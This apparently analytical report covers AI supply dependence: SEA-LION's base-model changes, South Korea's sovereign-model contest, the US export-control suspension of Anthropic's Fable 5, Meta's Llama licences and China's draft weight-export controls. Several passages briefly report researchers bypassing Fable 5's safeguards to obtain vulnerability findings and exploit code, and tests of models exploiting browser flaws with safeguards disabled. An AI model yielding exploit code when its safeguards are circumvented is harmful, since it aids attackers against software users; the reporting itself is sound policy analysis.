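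| Version | Base model | What AI Singapore did |
|---|---|---|
| v3 (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B | Trained on 200 billion tokens of English, code and regional languages, then on instructions |
| v4, Gemma version (2025) | Gemma 3 | Trained further on regional data |
| v4, Qwen version (November 2025) | Qwen3-32B | Trained on more than 100 billion regional tokens, then on about 8 million question-and-answer pairs |
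| v4.5 (May 2026) | Qwen3.6-27B | Trained it to imitate a larger Qwen model |

AI Singapore was adding suppliers at least as much as it was replacing them. As the table shows, version 3 already used both Meta's and Google's models, and version 4 came out on Gemma before it came out on Qwen. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) instead presents the November 2025 release as a break with Meta.

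AI Singapore has made public only some of its reasons for choosing each model. Before adopting Gemma 3, the team assessed the model and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. A tokenizer that breaks Thai or Tamil words into many small pieces makes the model slower and more expensive to run in those languages. TechNode points to Qwen's coverage of 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba Cloud quotes AI Singapore's Leslie Teo calling the collaboration a milestone in making AI more representative of Southeast Asia. That is a reason to work on regional languages, but it doesn't explain why Qwen was a better base than Gemma.

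Test results may explain why AI Singapore changed its base model from Gemma to Qwen. On SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, the Gemma version ranked fourth of 55 models. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* reports that the Qwen version ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion weights. The two rankings cover different sets of models, and each comes from the company that supplied the base model, so they don't show how much AI Singapore gained by changing. AI Singapore supplied regional data and ran the evaluation, while Alibaba helped with the training, and free engineering help of this kind could decide a close choice between base models.

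### What each change cost

With each new base, AI Singapore had to repeat the training, for the same reason that an old adapter doesn't fit a new model. A rough calculation suggests that the computing was cheap. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For Qwen3-32B and 100 billion tokens, that comes to

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.9 × 10²² operations

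An Nvidia H100 processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 13,300 hours for the run. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that would cost about $40,000. Failed runs, instruction training and salaries would add to this, perhaps by a lot, but the total would still be small for a national programme.

The regional data and the tests are harder to produce, but AI Singapore can reuse both, and neither depends on Alibaba. AI Singapore trained version 4.5 on an updated edition of its own instruction collection, SEA-Instruct, and evaluated the model with SEA-HELM. Its linguists and native speakers had adapted some of the SEA-HELM tests from English by hand.

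Alibaba contributed much more to the weights than AI Singapore did. It had already trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, so AI Singapore's 100 billion added less than 0.3%. Version 4.5 relies on Alibaba even more. According to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the team's training consisted only of merging and distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's probabilities. AI Singapore chose the material for distillation, but the model being imitated was Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion weights.

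This method also gives AI Singapore a reason to stay with Qwen. Copying probabilities token by token is easiest when both models split text the same way, and models from one family often do. To go back to Gemma, AI Singapore would want a larger model with a compatible tokenizer, or would have to train on written answers instead.

Overall, though, AI Singapore has been able to switch suppliers. It has used models from three suppliers since 2024, sometimes two at once, and has kept its data and tests. It might have moved from Qwen3 to Qwen3.6 because it was familiar with the Qwen family, as Xu and colleagues' theory of lock-in would predict, or equally because Qwen was still the best base available.

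SEA-LION is also an unusually easy case because AI Singapore exists to publish new versions, so it would pay for retraining even if it never changed supplier. Organisations that use SEA-LION may have no budget to retrain their adapters on each new base. Those that adopt version 4.5 also have to do their own safety training, because AI Singapore warns that it has not aligned the model for safety.

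### South Korea's independence rule

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest for a national model in June 2025. It selected five teams and planned to cut them to two through successive evaluations, lending processors to those still in the contest. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026).

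The teams also had to develop their models independently. On 15 January 2026 the ministry eliminated two teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI. NC AI's scores were too low. Naver Cloud, the cloud and AI arm of the country's largest web portal, performed well enough but failed the independence requirement.

The dispute concerned Naver's image encoder, the component a language model needs to convert images into lists of numbers that the rest of the model can process. Naver acknowledged that the encoder came from Alibaba's Qwen. Lee's *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* gives the cosine similarity between Naver's encoder and Qwen's as 99.51%.

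Vice minister Ryu Je-myung explained the decision in a briefing reproduced in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*. To count as independent, a team had to start with freshly initialised weights and train them itself. Ryu encouraged the use of open-source technology and accepted that developers commonly use outside encoders, but he faulted Naver for using an outside encoder's weights "as-is", without training them at all. He compared this to "free-riding on someone else's training experience".

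Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was a small part of the model. The ministry did not consider this explanation, which it said arrived after the evaluation had finished. Critics had also accused Upstage and SK Telecom of borrowing, but the ministry's experts treated those complaints as being about how the teams credited earlier work, and let both teams continue.

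The ministry then offered the empty place to any company, including the two it had eliminated. Naver Cloud, NC AI and the internet company Kakao said they were not considering it, and many in the industry thought the risk of a second public failure outweighed the benefits, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). Motif Technologies, a startup, joined the contest instead.

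The rule is a poor test of dependence on Alibaba. Alibaba could not take back Naver's copy of the encoder, and Naver had a replacement ready if it was right about its own encoders. The borrowed weights could have contained hidden faults, but the light retraining that might have met the ministry's objection would not reliably have removed them.

The rule makes more sense as a test of skill. A company that has trained every part of a model knows how to train the next one, and the ministry was paying for that knowledge. On this view, Naver was at fault for skipping part of the training. But then pass or fail is too crude a measure, since borrowing an encoder is weak evidence of whether a team can train a large language model. The ministry seems to have accepted some of this criticism, because it promised to score later entries by how much of the training a team had done itself.

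### From a national model to a frontier model

The second evaluation, in August, led to a dispute over how to measure quality. The ministry eliminated Motif, although its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores. Only the other three teams went on to the third stage.

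Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, experts' judgments for 35 and users' judgments for 25. According to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, first and last place were 4 points apart on benchmarks and 5 points apart in the user scores, and a different team led each category. The ministry said Motif's technology was excellent but its model was less usable. The margins were so small that a modest change to the weighting could have changed the result.

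By September, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon had said that the contest's evaluation system lagged behind global standards. Officials concluded that AI had advanced too quickly for the original plan. In October the ministry announced a separate project to build a frontier model, with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of state investment and matching private money. The project is due to start in 2027 (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The original contest will continue, with two finalists due in February, but its focus will shift to models for particular industries.

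Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, was unimpressed by the government's explanation. Han wrote that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy". *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) cites two academics who raise more specific problems. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to use the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave the contest's winners with few customers. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its target, because the frontier will be different next year.

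Naver Cloud has regained the government's favour. The Korea Times (2026) reported in September that a consortium led by the company had beaten SK Telecom's consortium to a government contract for a national cybersecurity model.

### Comparing the two strategies

SK Telecom trained its first entry, the 519-billion-weight A.X K1, from scratch over about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 processors. At the same assumed rent of $3 an hour, those 1.8 to 2.7 million processor-hours would cost $5 million to $8 million, compared with an estimated $40,000 for SEA-LION's Qwen version. Neither figure includes research or staff. Government support has cost far more than one training run. The ministry values the processors it is lending in the third stage at about 40 billion won, or $30 million, for each team over six months.

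The performance of the two countries' models is hard to compare because SEA-HELM measures Southeast Asian languages, while the index that the Korean ministry used measures general ability. A fairer test of Korea's approach would be to train Qwen further on Korean text, much as Singapore did for its own region, and compare the result with A.X K1 on Korean tasks. If the cheaper Qwen model did better, Korea would need to justify the contest on grounds other than quality.

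The ministry's target suggests that it might win. Ryu told reporters that aiming for parity with the richest American companies was unrealistic (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). The frontier project aims for a model nearly as good as China's best open ones. South Korea would therefore spend several billion dollars to approach the performance of models that Singapore can download for free.

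South Korea's spending would protect it if foreign developers stopped releasing open-weight models. Singapore's existing copies would keep working, but AI Singapore needs someone else to publish its next base model. Consensus Drift notes that Meta kept a recent model closed and that Alibaba has signalled a similar shift. A country cannot easily assemble an experienced training team after supply has ended. SK Telecom built A.X K1 in about four months and followed it with a model of 688 billion weights, so South Korea would already have some experience. This protection is the best argument for the contest, even if Korean models are somewhat worse than Chinese ones in the meantime.

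A somewhat worse model can also be good enough. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout, although Apertus is well behind the frontier.

South Korea has its own model weights but still depends on American processors. The government expects to spend 3.9 trillion of the frontier project's 4.7 trillion won, or 83%, on 10,000 Nvidia processors. An American export restriction could therefore delay the next Korean model, just as a decision by Alibaba could delay the next SEA-LION. Singapore also needs Nvidia's processors, but far fewer, and version 4.5 of SEA-LION runs on a single H100.

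The strongest argument for Singapore's approach is that it focuses on what a small country can usefully add. Singapore cannot realistically match Alibaba or Google in general ability, but it can collect Burmese and Tamil text, hire native speakers to write tests, and apply both to whichever base model is best that year. If one supplier closes its models or falls behind, AI Singapore can move to another at modest cost, as long as at least one capable developer keeps publishing open-weight models.

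South Korea could become that developer. SK Telecom released A.X K1 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so AI Singapore is free to build on it. It would be an awkward base today because SK Telecom designed it mainly for Korean and English, and it is about nineteen times the size of SEA-LION 4.5. Upstage, which is still in the contest, plans to add more Asian languages to its model, according to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지* (안 and 서, 2026).

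## What users lose when supply stops: Fable 5 and Llama

Users of Fable 5 and Llama both lost something when supply stopped, but the loss was much slower for Llama users. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's customers had no copy of the model to fall back on. AI Singapore's existing copies of Meta's Llama kept working, so it moved on from Llama without an emergency.

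### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two hosted models that share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, which used it to find weaknesses in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept running.

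Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script received its last reply shortly before 10 p.m., then an error message recommending Opus 4.8, an older and less capable Anthropic model. The shutdown came less than five hours after the order.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but if its tests are right, the order kept little from foreign attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere.

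Access returned in stages. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts the interruption at 18 days.

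The service that came back was slightly different. Anthropic had added a filter that stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Customers could not keep the old filter. If Marlow, the hypothetical grid contractor, had tested its system on the original service, it would have needed to repeat some of those tests.

Anthropic had also planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions and charge for it by usage, but in July it kept the model in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes this change to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Competition can protect customers from a provider's pricing, but it did not enable Anthropic to refuse the government's order.

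### What happened to European users

There is little evidence of serious harm to ordinary users in Europe. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the British MP Al Carns as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost access to Fable 5, but it names no hospital and describes no interrupted treatment. EGDF, a federation of European games developers' associations, complained that studios had lost tools for prototyping, translation and testing. It gave no figures and acknowledged that the industry needs better data on which models its studios depend on.

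Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when supply stopped, so few customers could have come to rely on it. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, expected the short-term economic damage to be modest. OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still available, and European public services had not yet built leading American models deeply into their work. That seems right, but for the same reasons the episode is a poor guide to how a shutdown would affect a hospital that had used one model for two years.

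Security agencies had more to lose, because few other models could do what Mythos 5 did. The order even affected the US National Security Agency, which was using the latest version. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of getting one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access it already had or only the prospect of access. The Next Web lists ENISA among the organisations that the order cut off. But The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* describes an offer of access that ENISA and Anthropic had yet to discuss. The second account fits better with Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, which reports that ENISA had only recently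 begun testing the model and did not have access to the newer version 5.1. The export order caused only part of the delay, since some of it came from negotiations over the terms, which had started in May.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy, and that many had not planned for a cut-off. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, says in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) that almost nobody had taken the idea of an American cut-off seriously. The same article cites research in which 43% of British organisations put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty when deciding where to run AI.

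The European Commission responded on 14 June, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that the Commission was examining the consequences for European users (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*). The Commission then had to negotiate with the White House because Anthropic could not restore access by itself.

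The Commission had already proposed a law to triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. More capacity could help European developers train competitive models, but it would not protect customers of American providers, which have to obey American orders wherever their servers are. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note the French AI and Digital Council published three days after the shutdown, makes this point about data centres in France.

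The Council says the shutdown made the threat of a "kill switch" real, and points to earlier, smaller cases. In 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after a US executive order. More recently, a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services because of US sanctions. The Council wants every organisation to keep an up-to-date assessment of these risks. It also criticises growing official distrust of open-weight models and calls on Europe to train its own advanced models.

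### Meta's licences and its change of course

Meta has limited Llama users through its licences and later by publishing fewer models. The best-known restriction, introduced with Llama 2 in July 2023, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may grant. Fortune (2023) treated the restriction as a way to shut out large rivals. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* still contains it.

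The clause counts users in the calendar month before each version's release. A company with 600 million users at that point could grow to 800 million and still use that version under the ordinary licence, but it would need Meta's permission for the next one. Meta's influence over a successful adopter therefore comes mainly from future releases.

The restriction on Europeans affects far more companies. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* does not license multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people domiciled in the European Union or companies with their principal place of business there. According to ConductAtlas, both Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, so the exclusion covers the whole release. The policy for Llama 3.3 contains the same exclusion, but it did not affect that version's 70-billion-weight model. In reply to ptrdvn's Hugging Face question,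 *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, Meta's team said the model was text-only.

In 2024, Meta announced that it would withhold a multimodal Llama model from the EU, blaming the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment." But ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* points out that Meta planned to release the model in Britain, which has similar data-protection laws.

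The exclusion does not apply to end users. A French electricity company may use a product that an American firm has built with Llama 4, but it is not allowed to download Llama 4 and fine-tune it. It gets the model's abilities without the independence that open weights are supposed to provide. The restriction is legal, not technical, so the files would still run on the company's machines. But a utility that has to show regulators it controls its systems could hardly build them on a model it has no right to use.

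Meta then shifted towards proprietary models. rgb.ir's *What Meta builds* reports that Meta has not published the weights of Muse Spark, which it placed above Llama in its range. In May 2026, the European Open Source AI Index still listed Llama 4, from April 2025, as the latest Llama, and Meta's developer FAQ lists no later version. By then, adopters that had planned their upgrades around Llama had waited 13 months for a successor. Companies in the EU had waited longer, because Llama 4 was never available to them.

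### What Llama's adopters did

Developers starting new projects mostly chose Qwen or another family instead of Llama. Meta had set no shutdown date, so organisations with existing Llama systems could move when it suited them, as AI Singapore did.

Old versions of Llama also remain in use inside other systems, such as several national models and the Llama-based version of DeepSeek's R1 in some Chinese hospitals. Nobody has published a count of the systems still in service. But Meta's change of course did not force any of them to stop, and some of their operators may not have noticed it.

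### How quickly each loss is felt

When supply stops, users who have downloaded a model's weights keep a working model, any customisation stored in it, and the choice of when to replace it. Their losses come later. The table compares their position with that of a Fable 5 customer in June 2026.

| | Fable 5 customer | User of old Llama weights |
|---|---|---|
| Working system | Lost within five hours, restored after 18 days | Kept |
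| Customisation | Prompts kept, but usable only with another model | Kept, including fine-tuned weights |
| Control of timing | None | Kept |
| Newer capability | Available again once access returned | Gap grows over months |
| Fixes for the model | Applied by Anthropic before relaunch | Missing from the first fault that someone finds |
| Community support | Little affected | Declines over a year or two |

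The difference in cost can be large at first. Suppose that Marlow's model saves it €1,000 a day. If the model were hosted and disappeared for 18 days, Marlow would lose €18,000. If Marlow held the weights and its developer stopped publishing, the system would lose ground only gradually. Suppose, as before, that the annual cost of using an old model rises by *d* = €80,000 for every year of age. The total loss after *t* years is then

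*dt*²/2

which is about €100 after 18 days. It takes eight months to reach €18,000. After two years it is €160,000, as much as Marlow would pay to switch.

If Marlow could switch at once to a substitute like Opus 4.8 and keep 90% of the savings, the 18 days would cost only €1,800. The ageing copy would cost more than that after about 11 weeks. Holding weights therefore helps most where a hosted model has no substitute, or where approving one takes months, as it might in a hospital.

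The loss of fixes is harder to estimate. Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 was a classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Marlow could put a similar filter in front of an old Llama model without changing the weights, but it would have to learn about the attack, collect examples and test the filter on its own. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on such safeguards in the month before the launch, which a grid contractor could not do.

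Community support also declines slowly. Volunteers make fewer adapters and compressed copies for a model that new users no longer choose, and engineers who know it well become harder to hire. The common serving programs will probably support Llama for years because so many people have used it, but they could drop a less popular model much sooner.

### Open weights and the need for new releases

The June shutdown strengthened the case for open weights. Gordon (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that users who download a model can avoid the controls that developers and governments place on access. The US order could not have removed a model from a Lyon hospital's own servers. Zhipu (Z.ai) used this argument when it released GLM-5.2 days after the shutdown, contrasting the model with ones that "can suddenly become unavailable".

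Users may give up little for this protection. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the best in the world. V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. Customers of hosted models can also keep a downloaded model as a backup, if they test it before they need it. Llama's decline left few users without a good alternative, because Alibaba, Google and others had published replacements by then. The technology companies' open letter on open weights makes a similar argument about avoiding dependence on one provider.

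All of this is persuasive about the model a user already has, but less so about the next one. Llama's adopters could switch to other open-weight models only because other developers were still publishing them. If every open-weight developer stopped today, a user who was six months behind the newest models would be two years behind in eighteen months. Marlow could probably manage, since an old model can still sort fault reports, but a security team would struggle because attackers would have newer models.

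Tests of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, suggest how much the newest models matter in security. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how British and American government institutes asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in the V8 browser engine. Kimi scored 32%, against 24% for the previous best open-weight model. But it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing on the target, which the best closed models did on about 20 of the 41 tasks. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. Still, a defender with only the previous open model would have had neither Kimi's improvement nor the closed models' larger advantage.

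Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights as one of several safeguards, and think open-weight models are more capable and more politically exposed than people usually assume. A government cannot recall published weights, but it can stop its companies from publishing more, as China's draft export controls of October 2026 would allow.

European researchers disagree about what to do. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thinks nobody should count on companies to keep releasing open weights, and wants Europe to have several AI developers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. His colleague Jonas Geiping, of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, doubts that Europe has the data centres or the electricity to support them. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute does not expect Europe to match models like Fable 5. He would secure access to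 American models through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by the threat of trade measures.

An ordinary contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the company had to obey the order. Röttger's plan could work only if the trade threat made Washington reluctant to issue such an order. Europe could pay an open-weight developer to promise its next three versions, but the developer's government could still forbid it to deliver them.

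## China's 2026 controls on exporting model weights

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on exporting the country's most advanced AI models, including their weights. Their Announcement No. 48 contains a draft addition to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. It also introduces a duty to register certain exports in advance, which took effect the same day.

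The draft lists 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. It would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) gives 15 November as the end of the public comment period. It is unclear whether the ministries have changed the draft since then or set a date for the final version.

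### The duty to register

The commerce ministry explained both measures in answers to reporters, published in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). A company must register on the ministry's online platform before it transfers ownership of a listed technology or licenses its use abroad. It must also register if the technology's owner or controller is about to become foreign. The ministry can add other cases.

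The duty to register covers exports that have begun but not finished, so a developer that agreed in September to supply a foreign customer with its next two models might have to register the remaining deliveries. The duty lasts until the final catalogue takes effect.

Each exporter decides whether its technology is on the list. The ministry wants to use registration to learn what companies plan to export and to help prevent risks. It mentions no approval step in its answers, so registration looks more like a notification than a permit, although advance notice of a release also gives the ministry time to object.

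### Which models the draft covers

The Chinese magazine 南风窗 sets out the numerical tests in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026). The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of them:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capability ranks in the global top ten

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to 网易智能's *阿里放出2.4万亿参数模型* (2026). That is 40% above the second threshold, so it qualifies regardless of its training cost or ranking. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, at 2.4 trillion, and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also qualify. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but it qualifies because 南风窗 places it in the world's top ten.

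The computing test is harder to meet than it looks. By the rule of thumb used earlier for SEA-LION, training takes six operations per weight per token. Many large Chinese models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and only those weights count. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3 was, would reach the threshold if the number of weights it used per token were at least

10²⁶ / (6 × 36 × 10¹²) ≈ 463 billion

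The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 uses about 22 billion parameters per token, so training it took roughly 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the compute threshold. The parameter test counts every parameter, including those not used for a given token, so models of this kind will probably meet that test before they reach the compute threshold.

The third test depends on how a model ranks against its rivals, so a model in tenth place would stop meeting it when a rival releases something better. The ministry has also promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue. In practice, the controls would apply to the newest models and stop applying to older ones. But a developer can't be sure before a launch where its model will rank, and summaries of the draft don't specify which ranking would be used. South Korea's national contest showed that the choice of ranking can matter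 a great deal.

None of this would affect Marlow, the hypothetical grid contractor, if it fine-tunes a Qwen model with 4 billion or 32 billion weights. The draft's rules on training data still could. They would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", two categories that Chinese law uses for information sensitive to national security. These rules apply to models of any size, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Since developers seldom publish their training data, Marlow couldn't check whether the rules covered a future small model.

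The draft also covers agents. An agent would count as high-performing if, for instance, it could break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of them, or if it could handle at least 200 outside tools and choose the right one 90% of the time. The draft would ban the export of high-performing agents intended mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. A Chinese company with such an agent for running substations might be unable to sell it to a foreign utility, though the wording doesn't make clear whether the ban covers only agents meant for China's own infrastructure.

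### Published weights and automatic licences

Kimi K3 meets the test for a restricted model, but the controls would have little effect on it because the ministry proposes to exclude technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, so foreign users could keep their copies and download more. 南风窗 reaches the same conclusion about DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of Qwen3.8-Max. The exclusion would not cover ERNIE 5.0, which is a closed model.

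This exclusion covers only what developers have already published. For new open-source releases, the ministry promises automatic licences, which it says would basically allow a technology to be exported as soon as the exporter reports it ("即报即出"). A developer would still have to apply. If the ministry grants every application, the requirement adds little more than paperwork. But it would give officials a procedure they could later use to slow or refuse a release, presumably without a new law.

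Automatic licences are also available only for restricted technologies. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer at the Dacheng firm who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies can apply to export those but can't export prohibited ones at all. This could matter for coding models, because the draft would prohibit exporting technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, but would only restrict technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. A strong general-purpose model can do some of both. If officials classified such a model as malicious-code technology, its developer could not use the open-source procedure. The ministry has given no sign that it reads the category so broadly, but companies have good reason to want clearer guidance, which Liu and a colleague say they are waiting for.

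### Access without a copy

The ministry asks whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a foreign user sends a question to a model in Shanghai, only the answer leaves China. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports how the ministry applies this test to the ways Chinese companies sell AI abroad. The table also shows how the ministry treats open releases and published weights.

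| What a company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers it through an API, app, website or online software service | Not a technology export |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not a technology export |
| Publishes new weights as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
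| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Controlled as a technology export |
| Leaves already published weights online | Outside the controls |

The second row is an exception to the general principle, because weights do leave China when a company puts a model on a foreign phone. Officials may think that models small enough to run on a phone are harmless.

The controls therefore apply to transfers of weights but not to hosted access. This would probably move some foreign users from copies they hold to services that can be withdrawn, though Beijing has not stated that as an aim. A developer could offer a new model through an API without permission, but would need a licence to publish the weights or install them for a customer. Developers also usually earn more from the API. Users who switched to it could suddenly lose access, as Anthropic's customers did when the US government restricted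 Fable 5.

The controls do little to push foreign users toward models hosted by Chinese developers as long as open releases get automatic licences. The push is strongest for models that developers never publish. For example, a foreign hospital that wanted a private copy of ERNIE 5.0 would depend on Baidu getting an ordinary export licence, but this rule would not stop it from sending its records to Baidu's servers instead.

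Tighter controls would probably hurt hosting companies first. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so few adopters will run it themselves. Many can instead use it through hosts outside China, as Cursor did with an earlier Kimi model through Fireworks AI. These hosts hold their own copies, which neither Moonshot nor Beijing can switch off. If Moonshot kept its next model on its own service, the hosts could not offer it, and customers who wanted it would have to deal with Moonshot directly.

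Developers may start with hosted access even if no rule requires it. Alibaba put a preview of Qwen3.8-Max on its cloud in July and promised to publish the weights "soon". 网易智能 noted that Alibaba had given no date, licence type or commercial limits, and had warned users in its documentation that it might replace or withdraw the preview. If more Chinese companies start with hosted access next year, it will be hard to tell how much of the change comes from export controls rather than ordinary commerce.

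### The reasons Beijing gives

The commerce ministry calls the revision routine. It has adjusted the catalogue several times since 2001 and says the new entries target no particular country. Its main concern in AI is that terrorists, criminals or other hostile groups could use technology such as automated malicious code against infrastructure, defence and government systems. The ministry also wants to encourage open source and international cooperation, and says most AI technology would remain free to export.

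The details partly support this account. The controls exempt everything already published and promise quick licences for the rest, which a government trying to cut foreigners off from Chinese models would be unlikely to do. Hosted access does little to address the stated danger, though, since a malicious user can ask for harmful code through an API. But the provider can monitor requests and block an account, which it can't do once someone has a copy of the weights. That is a reasonable security argument for treating weights and hosted access differently, even without any plan to gain power over users.

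The case of Manus, an AI agent company that began in China, suggests another motive. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. In April 2026, Chinese authorities ordered the parties to cancel the deal, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. 南风窗 argues that the case drove the new controls. The duty to register a change to foreign ownership fits that explanation well, because it would apply to a similar acquisition but not to an American company that downloads Qwen.

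The claim of equal treatment is less convincing. The ministry promises "more convenience and support" for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization when the exports are needed for training, sharing technology or making rules together. Xi Jinping announced the organization in July with 29 countries. Non-members would therefore face a harder path than members, even if the draft names no target.

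Yuyuan Tantian is more open about strategy than the ministry. Its post describes export management as a national capability that can be used for "targeted interception" of transfers that could endanger security and to gain greater influence over international rules. It also argues that outsiders can test a published model for far less than it cost to train, so safety assessment need not be left to the few companies at the frontier. This is a good argument for open release, which is at odds with the post's defence of export controls.

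### The first registrations and the new licences

On 22 October, less than a week after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations. Press reports treated this as permission. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) quotes a translation in which the two companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". A closer translation of the Chinese is that they registered and then completed their open-source release and overseas licensing, with no mention of being granted a right.

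*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) adds that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration did not open a new market. The post did not name the models, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. If the post is accurate, two well-known developers got through the procedure within days, and it suggests that companies treat an open release as a form of licensing for use abroad, which they have to register. The post is poor evidence of how officials would handle a more sensitive model.

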